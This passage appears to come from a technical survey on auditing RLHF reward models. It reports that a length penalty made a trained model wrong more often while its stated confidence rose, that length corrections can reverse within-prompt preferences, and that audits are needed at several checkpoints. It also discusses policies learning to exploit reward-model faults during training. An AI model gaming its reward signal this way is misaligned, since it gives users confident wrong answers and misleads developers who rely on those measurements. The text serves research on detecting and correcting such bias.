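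### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

A developer who finds a bias will usually try to remove it and then check that it has gone. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, show that such a check can succeed while the trained model gets worse. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps against Skywork-V2-8B, the reward model from the earlier search for biases. To counter a preference for length, they subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens, with four runs at each of three values of λ:

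| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length (tokens) | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open-ended questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence on TriviaQA | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Expected calibration error on TriviaQA | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened the responses as intended, but at λ = 8 the model was wrong more often on open-ended questions and its stated confidence rose slightly. The runs without a penalty stayed close to the original model on both measures, so the penalty caused these changes. Sycophancy didn't change significantly.

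Lamparth and colleagues' explanation is that penalizing length discourages hedging, which takes extra words, and that reward models already tend to score unhedged answers higher. This fits the earlier tests in which reward models preferred plainly stated wrong answers. However, stated confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, so most of the extra calibration error comes from the drop in accuracy. The 95% interval for accuracy at λ = 8 is also wide, from 29% to 52%. A run with the length penalty but no reward model would help show whether the reward model's preference for confidence was responsible, or whether a strong length penalty does this damage by itself.

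On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, a published correction for length tested on five reward models reduced the average correlation between reward and length across all responses from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-n compares only responses to the same prompt, and within prompts the four newer models now favoured shorter responses. For three of them, this preference was stronger than their original length preference in either direction. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the correction strengthened the same four models' preference for longer responses. For one model, the accuracy of the selected GSM8K answers fell by 3.6 points.

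Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed test set can rule out such failures, even if it uses the true quality of every response. In a simplified version of their example, the reward is the sum of length, confidence and quality, and a developer removes length from it. If longer responses from the language model tend to be better, with a correlation of 0.5, the change lowers the average quality after training by 0.5/β. If they tend to be worse, with a correlation of −0.5, it raises average quality by the same amount. Every score on the test set is the same in both cases, because only the language model differs, not the reward model or the test set.

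They also prove that measuring quality and the other suspected features on the trained models' responses is enough to tell success from failure. This is nearly true by definition, since they define success by those measurements. The result also covers only features somebody has listed. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed comes with enough evidence to pass this test.

### One audit beforehand or several during training

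An audit before training is still useful for choosing between reward models. Lamparth and colleagues describe an experiment with ten reward models whose training labels contained different amounts of noise. Accuracy on RewardBench predicted how well the resulting policies performed, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. But reward models with similar accuracy led to policies that performed substantially differently.

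A developer can make the first audit more relevant by using pairs in which both responses won a best-of-64 selection. To get 1,000 such pairs, the auditor samples and scores 128,000 responses, but people judge only the 1,000 pairs. Getting the same precision by reweighting ordinary pairs would take about a million judgements. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing corrections with this kind of selection, or with a short training run, on at least two language models, because the outcome depends on the language model.

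Best-of-n sampling can imitate only the early part of training. Its KL divergence, the usual measure of how far a policy has moved from its starting point, is at most about 3.2 for n = 64. Bai and colleagues report that the divergence during their training was typically below 100, so training could change a policy much more than best-of-64 does. Imitating a divergence of 20 would take more than a billion samples per prompt, so beyond the early stage an auditor needs responses from the model being trained.

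To improve their models, Bai and colleagues similarly collected new human comparisons of responses from their latest models about once a week, then retrained both the preference model and the language model. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting models to ones trained on a fixed dataset. This doesn't show that the new comparisons fixed any particular slice, and none of the other experiments followed a slice from an audit through training either.

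A repeated audit would collect perhaps 1,000 judgements at each checkpoint, enough to estimate overall agreement to within about 3 points. Ten checkpoints would need 10,000 judgements, as many as the test set in the running example. A slice with 3% of the prompts would supply only about 30 pairs per checkpoint, so the auditor should sample extra pairs from the groups that earlier audits flagged. The auditor should draw the rest from all prompts and run a new search at each checkpoint, because a fault that was too rare to find before can become common with training.

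The reward model's scores can help decide when to collect new labels, since they take very little compute to produce. If scores on one kind of prompt rise above the range that the last audit covered, as they did for harmful prompts in Bai and colleagues' experiment, that group needs new labels first. A fault can also grow while scores stay within the range, so some checks should follow a fixed schedule. By the time a check finds a fault, the language model may already have learned to exploit it, and the developer will need an earlier checkpoint to return to.
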